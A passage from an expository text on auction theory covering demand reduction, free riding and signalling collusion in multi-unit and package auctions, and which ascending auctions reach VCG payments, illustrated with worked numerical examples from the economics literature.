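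In one example, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder values both units equally, at an amount drawn at random between 0 and 100. In one equilibrium, each bids its true value for a first unit and 0 for a second. Each wins one unit and pays nothing, because the price is the highest rejected bid, which is 0.

To see why neither wants to bid more, suppose a bidder with value v raises its second bid slightly above b. If the rival's value is just above b, the bidder now wins a second unit, for a gain of v − b. If the rival's value is higher than that, the bidder still wins only one unit and has raised its own price. Per unit of increase in the bid, the expected change in surplus is

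(v − b)/100 − (100 − b)/100 = (v − 100)/100,

which is never positive. The best second bid is therefore 0, however much the bidder values the unit. The average total value is 100, compared with 133 if both units always went to the bidder who valued them more.

This example also has an efficient equilibrium, in which both bidders bid their true value for both units. Each then wins either both units or neither, so its own bid never sets the price it pays. But if a second unit is worth even slightly less than the first, truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium. The zero-revenue equilibrium is then the only one in which both bidders follow the same rule and never bid less when their values are higher.

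Ausubel and colleagues prove a more general result for bidders who value every unit equally up to some limit. If values are private and there is enough competition, an efficient equilibrium exists only if all bidders have the same limit and the supply is an exact multiple of it. With a limit of 25 per cent of the supply, the four highest bidders can each win their full amount. With a limit of 35 per cent, which the US Treasury applies to each bidder in its government debt auctions, two bidders can win 35 per cent each, leaving 30 per cent for a third. If everyone bids truthfully, the third bidder's bid for the missing 5 per cent is the highest rejected bid. The third bidder has a reason to lower that bid because it sets the price of the 30 per cent they win.

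### Size and the number of rivals

A second model by Ausubel and colleagues shows how the incentive depends on quantity and competition. All I bidders have the same marginal value, v − ρq, for the q-th unit, but they don't know how many units the seller will offer. With at least three bidders, there is one equilibrium in which bids fall in a straight line as quantity rises. Each bidder bids

v − ρq − ρq/(I − 2).

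The last term is the amount by which a bidder understates its value. It is zero for the first sliver of the good, grows in proportion to quantity, and shrinks as the number of bidders rises. If v is 100 and ρ is 2, the bids are:

| Quantity | True marginal value | Bid with 3 bidders | Bid with 4 bidders | Bid with 12 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 78 |
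| 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 56 |

In an auction with three bidders, a bidder who asks for more units raises its own price considerably, because only two rivals can give up units. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) finds that adding bidders, units or both significantly weakens demand reduction.

In this model, the units still go to the right bidders because every bidder understates its demand by the same amount. When valuations differ, a bidder with high values wants more units and understates more, so it wins too few and its smaller rivals win too many. Ausubel and colleagues don't consider this a decisive objection to uniform prices. Because large bidders leave units for small ones, the format may attract new competitors.

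A bidder may gain by letting a rival outbid it, even if it must bid a single price for all the units it wants. Yoon (2024), in *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints*, studies sealed auctions with this restriction, in which the lowest winning bid sets the price. Suppose ten units are for sale. Bidder 1 wants up to eight and values each at 10, while bidder 2 wants up to six and values each at 9. If bidder 1 outbids bidder 2's bid of b, it gets eight units at a price of b, for a surplus of 8(10 − b). If it bids 0, it gets the four units bidder 2 doesn't want and pays nothing, for a surplus of 40. Bidder 1 therefore prefers to bid 0 whenever bidder 2 bids more than 5.

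By the same reasoning, bidder 2 prefers its two leftover units if bidder 1 bids more than 6. In one equilibrium bidder 1 settles for its leftover units, and in another bidder 2 does. Yoon's procedure selects the first because bidder 1 is more willing to settle for them, even though it values each unit more. Bidder 2's high bid makes competing unattractive to bidder 1 and does not raise the price bidder 2 pays, because bidder 1's bid of 0 sets that price.

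A large bidder may know that it should demand less than it wants without knowing how much less. According to Kasberger and Woodward (2025), equilibrium strategies in multi-unit auctions are typically intractable because each bidder has private information about its value for every unit. Economists have solved only special cases, such as those above.

### Leaving another bidder to pay

A bidder who wants only one item has no other units to save on, but may still gain by holding back if another bidder will pay in its place. This can happen in a package auction, where bidders may bid on a set of items as a whole and the seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total.

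Suppose two items are for sale. One small bidder values the first item at 8, another values the second at 8, and a large bidder values the pair at 10 and either item alone at nothing. The efficient allocation gives each small bidder its item, for a total value of 16. The small bidders must together offer at least 10 to win. If both bid straightforwardly, each raises its bid whenever the large bidder is ahead, so they end up paying about 5 each.

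Now suppose a small bidder can stop at 3. The table gives the first small bidder's surplus, then the second's, ignoring the size of the bidding steps.

| | Second bids straightforwardly | Second stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First bids straightforwardly | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First stops at 3 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the first small bidder stops at 3, the second has to pay 7 to beat the large bidder, which it is willing to do because it still earns 1. But if both stop at 3, their bids total 6 and the large bidder wins. Each small bidder therefore wants the other to raise the total, which economists call a free-riding problem.

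In *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, Ausubel and Milgrom analyse this type of conflict in an auction where programs bid on the bidders' behalf. A bidder can hold back by subtracting a target profit from each of its values before reporting them, with zero as the minimum. Their theorem implies that when bidders know each other's values, any split of the 10 in which each small bidder pays between 2 and 8 is an equilibrium. The theory doesn't determine which split they will choose.

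Holding back is risky when values are private. If the second small bidder's value were 6 rather than 8 and the first stopped at 3, the pair could bid at most 9 together, and both would lose. The first bidder therefore needs to be confident that the other is able and willing to pay the rest.

The conflict also depends on the large bidder needing both items. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) shows that when items are substitutes for every bidder, straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium of such a package auction.

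Sometimes a bidder can hold back without making any other bidder pay more. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with licences for a narrow and a wide band of spectrum in the east and west of a country:

| Bidder | Wants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The narrow band in both regions | 10 |
| 2 | The wide band in both regions | 20 |
| 3 | The wide band in both regions | 25 |
| 4 | Both bands in the east | 10 |
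| 5 | Both bands in the west | 10 |

Bidders 1 and 3 should win. Competition from bidder 2 will push bidder 3's price up to 20, which is also the most that bidders 4 and 5 can offer together. Bidder 1 can therefore wait and win for almost nothing. But if it bids straightforwardly, it will probably raise its bid in early rounds, when bidders 4 and 5 are ahead and bidder 3's bid is still low. It will then pay more than it needed to, because bidder 3's later bids would have beaten bidders 4 and 5 with almost no help.

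### Signals and retaliation

Demand reduction and free riding can both work in sealed auctions. In auctions with rounds, bidders can also use their bids to propose a division of the items and to punish anyone who rejects it. Ausubel and colleagues therefore expect demand reduction to be more pronounced in ascending auctions.

Ausubel describes an extreme result from his 1999 work with Jesse Schwartz. Two bidders take turns bidding on identical units. The first bids the opening price on slightly more than half the units, the second bids the next possible price on the rest, and the auction ends. This is the only equilibrium in which each bidder's plan remains optimal whatever bids came before, so the bidders don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

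Coordination is harder when the items differ, but *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects* (Brusco and Lopomo, 2002) shows that bidders can still divide the items among themselves at low prices. *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk) describes the case of two bidders and two items. Each bidder first bids on the item it prefers. If they choose different items, both stop bidding. If they choose the same one, they compete for it until one would rather switch to the other item at its low price. If either bidder breaks this pattern, competitive bidding on both items follows.

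In one example, bidder 1 values item a at 96 and item b at 72, while bidder 2 values them at 6 and 54. Each bidder values the pair at the sum of the two items' values, and the lowest possible bid is 1. Bidder 1 bids only on a and bidder 2 only on b, and the auction ends with each paying 1. Under competitive bidding, bidder 1 would have won both items for a total of 60.

Bidder 1 earns 95 from this arrangement, less than the 108 it would have earned by competing. But it doesn't know bidder 2's values. Suppose it knows only that they are independent draws between 0 and 100, and that bidder 2 prefers b. It would then expect to earn only about 75 by competing, since bidder 2 might value both items highly. Accepting the division is therefore bidder 1's best choice given what it knows, although it would regret the choice if it learned bidder 2's values. The strategies form an equilibrium for certain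 beliefs about values, but not an ex post equilibrium.

In a second example, both bidders start by bidding on item a. Bidder 1 values a at 38 and b at 8, and bidder 2 values them at 36 and 29. When the price of a reaches 8, bidder 2 could bid 9 and earn at most 27, or switch to b and earn 28. It switches, and the auction ends at prices of 8 for a and 1 for b. Competitive bidding would have produced the same allocation at prices of 36 and 8.

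The threat of retaliation is credible because competitive bidding is an equilibrium. Once one bidder starts competing on both items, the other can do no better than to compete too.

Such a division can be very wasteful. Suppose that winning both items in the first example would add 101 to either bidder's value. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk report that the bidders may still split the items for 1 each and forgo the extra 101, because they expect competition to use it up.

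Signalling of this kind requires more than demand reduction by a single bidder:

- There must be few bidders. With more than two, the strategy calls for competitive bidding until only two remain, which uses up much of the possible saving. Brusco and Lopomo find that the scope for collusion narrows as the number of bidders per item rises.
- The bidders must interpret the early bids in the same way and expect the same punishment. The auction gives them no opportunity to agree on this in advance.
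- They must be able to afford retaliation. Brusco and Lopomo (2002), in *Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Budget Constraints*, point out that bidders with tight budgets may be unable to punish a defector. However, even a small chance that budgets are tight can reduce competition, because a bidder with plenty of money can pretend to be short of it.
- They must be able to send signals and react to them. *On Some Collusive and Signaling Equilibria in Ascending Auctions for Multiple Objects* finds that many of these equilibria disappear in a clock auction, though some based on retaliation survive. If programs do all the bidding from valuations reported at the start, Ausubel and Milgrom show that no reports by its rivals can deter a bidder from offering its full value for an additional item.

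Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (2005), in *Low-Revenue Equilibria in Simultaneous Ascending-Bid Auctions*, argue that low-price equilibria exist under mild conditions that many auctions in use are likely to meet.

### When a signal helps efficiency

Signals don't always make the allocation worse. Lavi and Oren, in *Side-Communication Yields Efficiency of Ascending Auctions*, study an ascending auction for two items that are substitutes, and find that a single exchange of messages can make it efficient in an ex post equilibrium. They use this example:

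| | a alone | b alone | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Bidder 2 | 10 | 5 | 14 |

If both bid straightforwardly, bidder 2 pays more than its VCG payment, as in Gul and Stacchetti's example. Bidder 1 stops asking for b when both prices reach 2. Once the price of a reaches 8, bidder 1 switches between the items and pushes both prices up, until bidder 2 gives up a at 9. Bidder 2 then gets b for 3, which is 1 more than its VCG payment. It could have saved that 1 by giving up a when its price reached 8, but it couldn't have known then that it wouldn't win both items.

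Lavi and Oren prove that this type of auction has no efficient ex post equilibrium if bidders cannot send messages. In any efficient ex post equilibrium, bidders must pay their VCG payments. A bidder who most wants both items must also ask for both, because if she asked for only one, a rival could sometimes win the other almost for free.

Suppose bidder 1 values either item, or both together, at 4. Bidder 2 values the pair at 12, one item at 11, and the other at 10. In the efficient allocation, bidder 2 gets the item it values at 11 and its VCG payment is 0, so the price of that item must never rise. Bidder 2 starts by asking for both items, so bidder 1 must ask only for the item bidder 2 values at 10. But bidder 1 must make its first request without knowing which item that is.

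In the equilibrium with messages, both bidders bid straightforwardly until one is about to start switching between items. In the first example, bidder 1 announces that it is about to do so when the price of a reaches 8. Bidder 2 values a at 5 more than b, which is less than the price difference of 6, so it tells bidder 1 to keep asking for a. Bidder 1 does so, and the price of b stays at 2. Bidder 2 still gives up a at 9, and both bidders make their VCG payments.

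This equilibrium doesn't depend on retaliation, but bidder 1 gains nothing by following the advice, since it pays 9 for a whether or not it does. Lavi and Oren acknowledge this weakness and suggest that dealings outside the auction might give bidder 1 a reason. If the same companies compete in several auctions, for instance, bidder 1 may need the same favour in another.

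## Which payments make straightforward bidding an equilibrium

In Lavi and Oren's auction for two items, an efficient ex post equilibrium required every bidder to make its VCG payment. More generally, if losers pay nothing and an auction is efficient for all bidder values, straightforward bidding can be an ex post equilibrium only if it leads to VCG payments. Ascending item prices produce these payments when one item is for sale or when each bidder wants only one, but often don't when bidders want several.

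### The menu behind an auction

Suppose all bidders except i follow their equilibrium strategies. By the taxation principle, bidder i then in effect faces a menu on which each bundle S has a price tᵢ(S) that doesn't depend on i's own valuation. In equilibrium, bidder i gets the bundle with the largest

vᵢ(S) − tᵢ(S).

Efficiency also determines which bundle bidder i should get. Let Wᵢ(S) be the largest total value the other bidders can get from the items outside S. An efficient allocation gives bidder i the bundle with the largest

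vᵢ(S) + Wᵢ(S).

The two expressions select the same bundle for every valuation if tᵢ(S) equals a constant minus Wᵢ(S). If losers pay nothing, then tᵢ(∅) = 0, so the constant must be Wᵢ(∅). This gives

tᵢ(S) = Wᵢ(∅) − Wᵢ(S),

which is the value the others lose when bidder i takes S, or its VCG payment.

If bidder i could have any of a wide range of valuations, other menus would sometimes lead it to choose inefficiently. With one item and a highest rival value of 7, the menu price must be 7. At a price of 8, a bidder with a value of 7.50 wouldn't buy, although it values the item most. At a price of 6, a bidder with a value of 6.50 would buy, although a rival values the item more. Similarly, if the price of one bundle were too high by 1 relative to another, some bidder for whom the first was the efficient choice by a margin of 0.50 would choose the second.

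Which payments work depends on the range of possible valuations. If the bidder's value could only be 5 or 10, any price between 5 and 10 would lead to the efficient outcome. Green and Laffont proved that if every valuation is possible, payments must equal VCG payments apart from a fee that doesn't depend on the bidder's own report. (The fee is zero if losers pay nothing.) Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proves that this still holds for a smaller class of valuations if any valuation in the class can change gradually into any other without leaving the class.

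In the proof, the bidder's true valuation and its report are both points on such a path. Let f(m, y) be the total value that results when the true valuation is y and the bidder reports m. Let g(m) be the amount the bidder receives beyond what VCG payments would give it. An honest report maximizes f, because the auctioneer chooses the efficient allocation. Honesty is optimal only if it also maximizes f + g. A small change in the report near m = y has no first-order effect on f or f + g, so it has no first-order effect on g. This is true almost everywhere along the path, so g is constant.

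The class of gross-substitutes valuations is rich enough because a path within the class connects any two of them. The first valuation can shrink gradually to zero, and the second can then grow from zero. This path stays within the class even though an average of the two valuations may violate gross substitutes. Holmström notes that a path made of several smooth pieces is sufficient.

The theorem can fail when valuations have kinks. Suppose a person loses 1 for each unit by which a public decision misses their ideal level, and nobody else cares about the decision. An organizer could pay this person half of the ideal level they report. By exaggerating by 1, the person would gain 0.50 in payment but lose 1 from the decision, so they would still be honest. Holmström gives an example of this kind.

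A designer can use more payment rules if honesty only has to be the best choice on average, given each bidder's beliefs about the others. If values are independent, payments then have to match the VCG formula only in expectation. A seller who doesn't insist on efficiency also has more options. With a reserve price of 8, a bidder who values the item at 10 and has a rival who values it at 7 pays 8 rather than 7. The bidder still does best to stay in until the price reaches 10, but if they valued the item at 7.50, it would go unsold.

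### One bundle at two prices

In Gul and Stacchetti's two-item example, bidder 1 values a at 8, b at 9 and the pair at 12. Under straightforward bidding, bidder 2 pays 7 for b rather than its VCG payment of 4. The table shows what bidder 2 could buy if bidder 1 bids straightforwardly.

| Bundle | Bidder 2's value | VCG menu price | Lowest price available in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 3 |
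| b | 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 4 |
| a and b | 14 | 12 | 17 |

As described earlier, bidder 2 can get b for 4 by asking for b alone in every round. Bidder 1 is content with a at that price, because adding b would raise its value by only 4. Bidder 2's surplus is then 4, compared with 1 from straightforward bidding.

The auction therefore sells bidder 2 the same bundle at two different prices, even though bidder 1 follows the same strategy in both cases. Bidder 2 pays the higher price under straightforward bidding because it also bids on item a. At prices of 3 and 4, bidder 1 would soon accept either item, but bidder 2 wants both, so both prices rise by another 3 before bidder 2 gives up item a.

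Bidder 1 has no similar opportunity. Its VCG menu lists a at 6, b at 8 and the pair at 14, and the bidder's best choice is a, which it already gets for 6.

### Deviations that fit no valuation

De Vries, Schummer and Vohra (2005), in *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects*, point out two gaps in the argument that no bidder can gain by deviating if straightforward bidding leads to VCG payments. According to that argument, a bidder who acts as though it had a different valuation gets the result of a false report to the VCG mechanism, and a bidder never gains from such a report.

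One gap is that a bidder may behave in a way that fits no valuation. For example, it could name item a as its only favourite when both items cost 1, then item b as its only favourite when both cost 2. Even if every valuation leads to VCG payments, that result doesn't cover this bidder, and the rules might even give it an item for free. The other gap is that a bidder may imitate a valuation for which the auction doesn't produce VCG payments.

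Neither gap matters if a bidder cannot win any bundle for less than that bundle's VCG menu price, however it bids. A straightforward bidder then gets the bundle it most prefers at the menu prices, while a bidder that deviates gets some bundle and pays at least its menu price.

Gul and Stacchetti use this approach for their own auction. Suppose a bidder bids arbitrarily and wins bundle X at final prices p. They construct a valuation in which each item in X is worth 1 more than its final price and every other item is worth nothing. A bidder with this valuation would want exactly X at prices p, so p would clear the market for this bidder and its rivals. VCG payments never exceed market-clearing prices under gross substitutes, so the bidder paid at least the menu price of X.

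So straightforward bidding is an equilibrium of their auction for any class of gross-substitutes valuations in which the lowest market-clearing prices always equal VCG payments. This holds whatever the rivals' valuations are, as long as the rivals bid straightforwardly. De Vries and colleagues show that bidders in their own auction also pay at least their VCG payments, but they close the first gap with rules against bidding behaviour that no valuation could produce.

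### When each bidder wants one item

The lowest market-clearing prices equal VCG payments when a single item is for sale, or when many different items are for sale and each bidder wants only one. *Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) describes one ascending auction that reaches these prices exactly and another that comes as close as the auctioneer likes.

In the exact version, as Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it, bidders name all the items they most want at current prices in each round. A set of items is overdemanded if more bidders want only items in that set than there are items in it. The auctioneer finds an overdemanded set that contains no smaller overdemanded set and raises the prices of its items. The auction ends when every bidder can have an item it most wants or is content to get nothing.

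Take three bidders and two items:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Bidder 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Bidder 3 | 2 | 5 |

At prices of 0, bidders 1 and 2 both want a, so the auctioneer raises its price. Once a costs 1, bidder 1 is equally happy with b. No single item is now overdemanded, but three bidders are competing for two items, so both prices rise together. The auction stops at 6 for a and 5 for b, when bidder 3 no longer gains by buying. Bidder 2 gets a and bidder 1 gets b.

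The payments that make straightforward bidding an equilibrium are the VCG payments. Without bidder 1, the others could get a value of 8 + 5 = 13. They get 8 when bidder 1 takes part, so bidder 1 should pay 13 − 8 = 5. Without bidder 2, the others could get 10 + 5 = 15. They get 9 when bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 should pay 15 − 9 = 6.

The price of an item here equals what the other bidders would gain if its buyer were absent. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would move from b to a, raising its value by 1, and bidder 3 would take b, raising its value by 5. The total is 6, the price of a. At the lowest market-clearing prices, a chain of this kind starts from every item with a positive price and ends with a bidder who holds nothing or an item priced at 0. Otherwise, the auctioneer could lower some prices and still clear the market. Each bidder in the chain is indifferent between what it holds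 and the item it would take, so the bidders' gains in value add up to the price of the first item.

The chain fails when bidders want several items. In Gul and Stacchetti's example, b costs 7 because bidder 1 would be willing to move from a to b, and bidder 2, who wants a in addition to b, would then pay 6 for a. Without bidder 2, nobody would take a, so bidder 1 would keep it and add b, which raises bidder 1's value by 4.

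Herman Leonard proved in 1983 that the lowest market-clearing prices equal VCG payments when each bidder wants one item. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain this result using linear programming. An efficient allocation solves a linear programme that limits each bidder to one item. A bidder's surplus at market-clearing prices is the shadow price of its limit, which is the rate at which total value falls when the limit tightens slightly. Tightening the limit to zero removes the bidder, and total value then falls by the bidder's marginal product. At the lowest market-clearing prices, the bidder's surplus equals its marginal product.

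With bundles, reducing a bidder's limit slightly and removing the bidder completely can give different answers, because the programme may assign fractions. Suppose bidder 2's limit in the two-item example falls from 1 to 0.9. The programme can give bidder 2 an 80 per cent share of b alone and a 10 per cent share of the pair, and give bidder 1 the remaining 90 per cent of a and 10 per cent of b. Total value falls from 16 to 15.9, a rate of 1 per bidder removed. Removing bidder 2 completely reduces total value to 12, a loss of 4. Bidder 2's surplus is 1 at the auction's final prices but 4 with VCG payments.

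More competition can close this gap. Gul and Stacchetti report that with m items, the lowest market-clearing prices equal VCG payments if the market contains at least m + 1 copies of every bidder and every item. In the example, two copies are enough. When one copy of bidder 2 is absent, the other would pay 6 for a second item, so the VCG payment for b rises from 4 to 7.

The standard model behind VCG payments treats a bidder's value for an item as a fixed sum of money, but in practice that value may depend on how much money the bidder has left. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, drop this assumption for auctions in which each bidder wants one item. They prove that charging the lowest market-clearing prices is the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy while meeting four other conditions: nobody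 is worse off for taking part, equal bidders do equally well, every item goes to somebody, and nobody receives a subsidy.

### What a single list of prices can reveal

An auctioneer can use what bidders reveal during the auction as well as the final prices. When Gul and Stacchetti's auction reaches prices of 3 and 4, bidder 1 reveals that adding b to a is worth exactly 4 to them. This amount is bidder 2's VCG payment, so the auctioneer could let the auction finish as usual and then charge bidder 2 only 4.

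But Gul and Stacchetti prove that an auctioneer can't always make this correction. Their theorem covers auctions with at least three bidders and four items, where bidders may have any gross-substitutes valuations. The auctioneer announces one price per item, the same for every bidder, and never lowers it. Price changes can depend only on what bidders have asked for so far, while payments can depend in any way on the price path. No such auction produces the VCG outcome for every combination of valuations.

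The proof uses four items, a, b, c and d, and two unknown numbers, x and y, each between 1 and 3. Bidders 2 and 3 each want at most one of a and c:

| | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 | 6 | x |
| Bidder 3 | y | 6 |

In one efficient allocation, bidder 1 gets a and c, bidder 2 gets b, and bidder 3 gets d. If bidder 3 were absent, bidder 1 could take d instead of c without losing any value, and bidder 2 could add c, which is worth x to it. Bidder 3's VCG payment is therefore x. By the same reasoning, bidder 2's payment is y.

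To learn x, the auctioneer has to offer prices at which bidder 2 would consider taking c rather than a. At those prices, c costs at most x and a costs at least 6 − x more than c, so c costs less than 3 and a costs more than 3. To learn y, the auctioneer needs bidder 3 to consider a rather than c, so a must cost less than 3 and c more than 3. After learning either number, the auctioneer would have to lower a price to learn the other.

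The menu argument implies that no auction of this type can be efficient for all gross-substitutes valuations, charge losers nothing, and make straightforward bidding an ex post equilibrium at the same time.

In *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions*, Blumrosen and Nisan call this impossibility delicate because it disappears if the auctioneer can run several ascending price paths. They prove more robust results for bidders with arbitrary valuations. An ascending auction can't always find the efficient allocation if it prices only individual items, even with separate prices for each bidder, or if it prices bundles but shows every bidder the same prices. Neither type can guarantee more than about 4/√m of the maximum total value, where m is the number of items. With 10,000 items, that is 4 per cent. These results hold whatever the payments are, even if bidders follow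 the auction's instructions.

### A separate price list for each bidder

De Vries and colleagues give each bidder its own price for every bundle. In each round, bidders name all the bundles they most want. The auctioneer checks whether any allocation that would bring in the most revenue at current prices satisfies everyone. If none does, it finds a minimally undersupplied group of bidders, which is a group it can't fully satisfy but could if any one member were removed. It then raises the price each member faces by 1 for every bundle that member named.

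In the two-item example, both bidders start by asking for the pair, so only its price rises. Bidder 1 begins asking for b as well when its pair costs 3, and for a when its pair costs 4. Bidder 2 doesn't ask for b alone until its pair costs 6, so its price for b starts rising later. The auction stops at these prices:

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for bidder 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Prices for bidder 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

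Bidder 1 would have a surplus of 2 from any of the three bundles, and bidder 2 would have a surplus of 4. Selling a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 2 brings in 10, the same revenue as selling both items to either bidder. Both bidders make their VCG payments.

A shared price list couldn't support this outcome, because bidder 1 could then buy b for 4 and would prefer it to a at 6. De Vries and colleagues note that anonymous prices can work only if no bidder would prefer another bidder's bundle at the price that bidder pays.

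Giving each bidder a separate price list also removes the obstacle in Gul and Stacchetti's proof. The auctioneer needs a high price for a and a low price for c on bidder 2's list to learn x, and a low price for a and a high price for c on bidder 3's list to learn y. With separate lists, it can set both pairs of prices at once without lowering any price.

The auction always reaches an efficient allocation, but it needs a further condition to reach VCG payments. With V(M) denoting the largest total value available to a group of bidders M, the condition is that for any bidder j and any groups M ⊆ M′ that don't include j,

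V(M ∪ {j}) − V(M) ≥ V(M′ ∪ {j}) − V(M′).

Under this condition, called submodularity, a new bidder never adds more total value when more bidders are already present. Submodularity holds if every valuation satisfies gross substitutes, so the auction succeeds in all the cases that Gul and Stacchetti's theorem covers. Ausubel and Milgrom's package auction also reaches VCG payments under submodularity.

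A weaker condition, called bidders are substitutes, compares groups only with the full set of bidders N. For every group M,

V(N) − V(N∖M) ≥ Σⱼ∈ₘ [V(N) − V(N∖j)].

Any group of bidders must contribute at least as much together as the sum of its members' individual marginal products. This condition holds exactly when some set of personal bundle prices both clears the market and gives every bidder its VCG surplus. But an ascending auction also has to reach those prices without overshooting. In early rounds, a bidder may compete with only some of its eventual rivals, and submodularity ensures that this competition doesn't push the bidder's prices too high.

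Reaching all the VCG payments together is harder than reaching one. De Vries and colleagues prove that, for any valuations and any one bidder chosen in advance, the auction ends with that bidder's VCG payment if the auctioneer leaves that bidder out of the undersupplied group whenever possible.

### When some items are complements

De Vries and colleagues also show that personal prices aren't enough once a bidder violates gross substitutes. In their example, α is −1, 0 or 1, and bidder 1 values the pair at more than the sum of its parts:

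| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Bidder 3 | 8 + α | 2 + α | 8 + α |

Bidder 2 should get b and bidder 3 should get a. Without bidder 2, the best choice would be to give bidder 1 the pair, for a value of 16. Bidder 2's VCG payment is therefore 16 − (8 + α) = 8 − α, so the auctioneer has to learn α. Bidder 3's VCG payment is 16 − 10 = 6.

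Bidder 3 doesn't reveal α while its price for a is at most 6. Changing α changes all of bidder 3's values by the same amount, so it never changes which bundle bidder 3 prefers. α matters only when bidder 3 would rather buy nothing, and that can't happen until a costs at least 7. If bidder 3 pays the final price of a, and that price must be 6, the price can't have been 7 earlier in the auction.

When two items are for sale to at least three bidders and one bidder's valuation violates gross substitutes, the general theorem shows that the other bidders can have gross-substitutes valuations for which no ascending auction always produces VCG payments. The theorem covers auctions with personal bundle prices in which winners pay the final price of their bundle. Gul and Stacchetti's theorem covers any payment rule but only auctions with a single list of item prices, so neither theorem implies the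 other.

The bidders-are-substitutes condition also fails in this example. When α = 0, bidders 2 and 3 each have a marginal product of 2, but together they add only 2 to the total value. Their VCG payments total 14, less than the 16 that bidder 1 would pay for both items, so no market-clearing prices could match them. The example leaves open whether an ascending auction could succeed whenever market-clearing prices do match the VCG payments.

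Lamy (2009) proves in *Ascending auctions* that no auction of the kind de Vries and colleagues define reaches VCG payments in every case, even if the possible valuations guarantee that some market-clearing personal prices match those payments. The bidders-are-substitutes condition is therefore not enough by itself to ensure that such an auction reaches them.

A simpler example from Lamy shows how an auction can overshoot. Two identical units are for sale. Bidder 1 values one unit at 10 and has no use for a second. Bidders 2 and 3 value each unit at 4. Bidder 4 values the pair at 7 and a single unit at 0. Bidder 1's VCG payment is 4, because the other bidders' total value falls from 8 to 4 when bidder 1 takes a unit.

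Submodularity fails here because bidder 1 adds more to the total value when it has more rivals. It adds 3 if bidder 4 is its only rival (the total rises from 7 to 10) and 6 when everyone is present (the total rises from 8 to 14). In one version of the auction, bidder 1 has to raise its bid in early rounds to help beat bidder 4's offer for the pair. Bidders 2 and 3 later bid enough that a lower bid from bidder 1 would have won, but its price can't come down. It pays 6, although it could have paid about 4 by bidding as though a unit were worth just over 4 to it.

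To show that no rule for choosing whose prices to raise can always avoid this mistake, Lamy constructs a case with 11 items and five bidders. Each bidder's favourite bundle at prices near 0 is known in advance, so the auctioneer learns nothing until it raises the price of somebody's favourite. But whichever bidder it chooses, the others might have valuations for which that bidder should get its favourite for free. By then the bundle's price is already above 0, so the bidder will overpay unless the auctioneer gives it a discount after the last round.

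## Ascending auctions that charge VCG payments

An auctioneer can use an ascending auction to learn what bidders want, then charge them VCG payments calculated from their bids rather than the prices at which they bid. For identical units, the auctioneer only has to track when each bidder's rivals give up units. For different goods, it needs more information, which it can get by running extra auctions or by letting prices keep rising after it knows who should win.

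### Clinching identical units

Ausubel's 2004 auction sells identical units one by one as a single price rises. At each price, bidders say how many units they want, and they may later lower that number but not raise it. If a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, that bidder is sure to win the rest. The bidder "clinches" those units at the current price, even if the price later rises.

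With M units for sale, let xⱼ(p) be the number that bidder j wants at price p. By then bidder i has clinched

Cᵢ(p) = max(0, M − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(p))

units. Each time this number goes up, bidder i pays the current price for the additional units.

Take the earlier auction of three units, in which A values successive units at 10, 8 and 3, B values them at 7 and 2, and C values a single unit at 6. If everyone bids straightforwardly, the auction goes as follows:

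| Price | A wants | B wants | C wants | Newly clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | One unit by A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | One unit each by A and B |

When the price reaches 2, B and C want only two of the three units, so A clinches one. When C drops out at 6, A and B clinch one each. A pays 2 + 6 = 8 and has a surplus of 10, while B pays 6 and has a surplus of 1. These are the VCG payments. Without A, its two units would have gone to C, who values one at 6, and to B, who values a second at 2.

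A no longer gains by reducing its demand. If it asks for one unit throughout, it still clinches that unit at 2, for a surplus of 8, but gives up a second unit that is worth 8 and costs 6. When every unit sold at the final price, the same reduction raised A's surplus from 6 to 8.

Ausubel proves that straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium, and remains one after any sequence of earlier bids. The proof requires that each additional unit be worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

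Straightforward bidding isn't a dominant strategy if bidders can see each other's requests. Suppose B plans to ask for two units until A wants only one, and then to quit. If A bids straightforwardly, it clinches one unit at 6 and gives up on a second at 8, for a surplus of 4. If it asks for one unit from the start, B quits almost immediately and A's surplus is close to 10. (The plan is a costly one for B, which pays 14 for two units worth 9 if A bids straightforwardly.)

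If the auctioneer tells bidders only whether the auction is still open, such reactions are impossible and straightforward bidding is dominant. But then the auctioneer can't even tell A that it has clinched a unit, because that would reveal how much B and C want. *The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) extends clinching and likewise finds that honest bidding is an ex post equilibrium with VCG payments, and becomes dominant when bidders learn nothing about each other's bids.

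Clinching also has equilibria with very low revenue. In one of Ausubel's examples, two bidders compete for two units. The first bidder values successive units at 4 and 2, and the second values them at 3 and 1. If both bid straightforwardly, each wins one unit, and the first pays 1 while the second pays 2. If each asks for only one unit from the start, each still wins one but pays nothing. Neither can gain by asking for a second unit, since that would only raise the other's payment.

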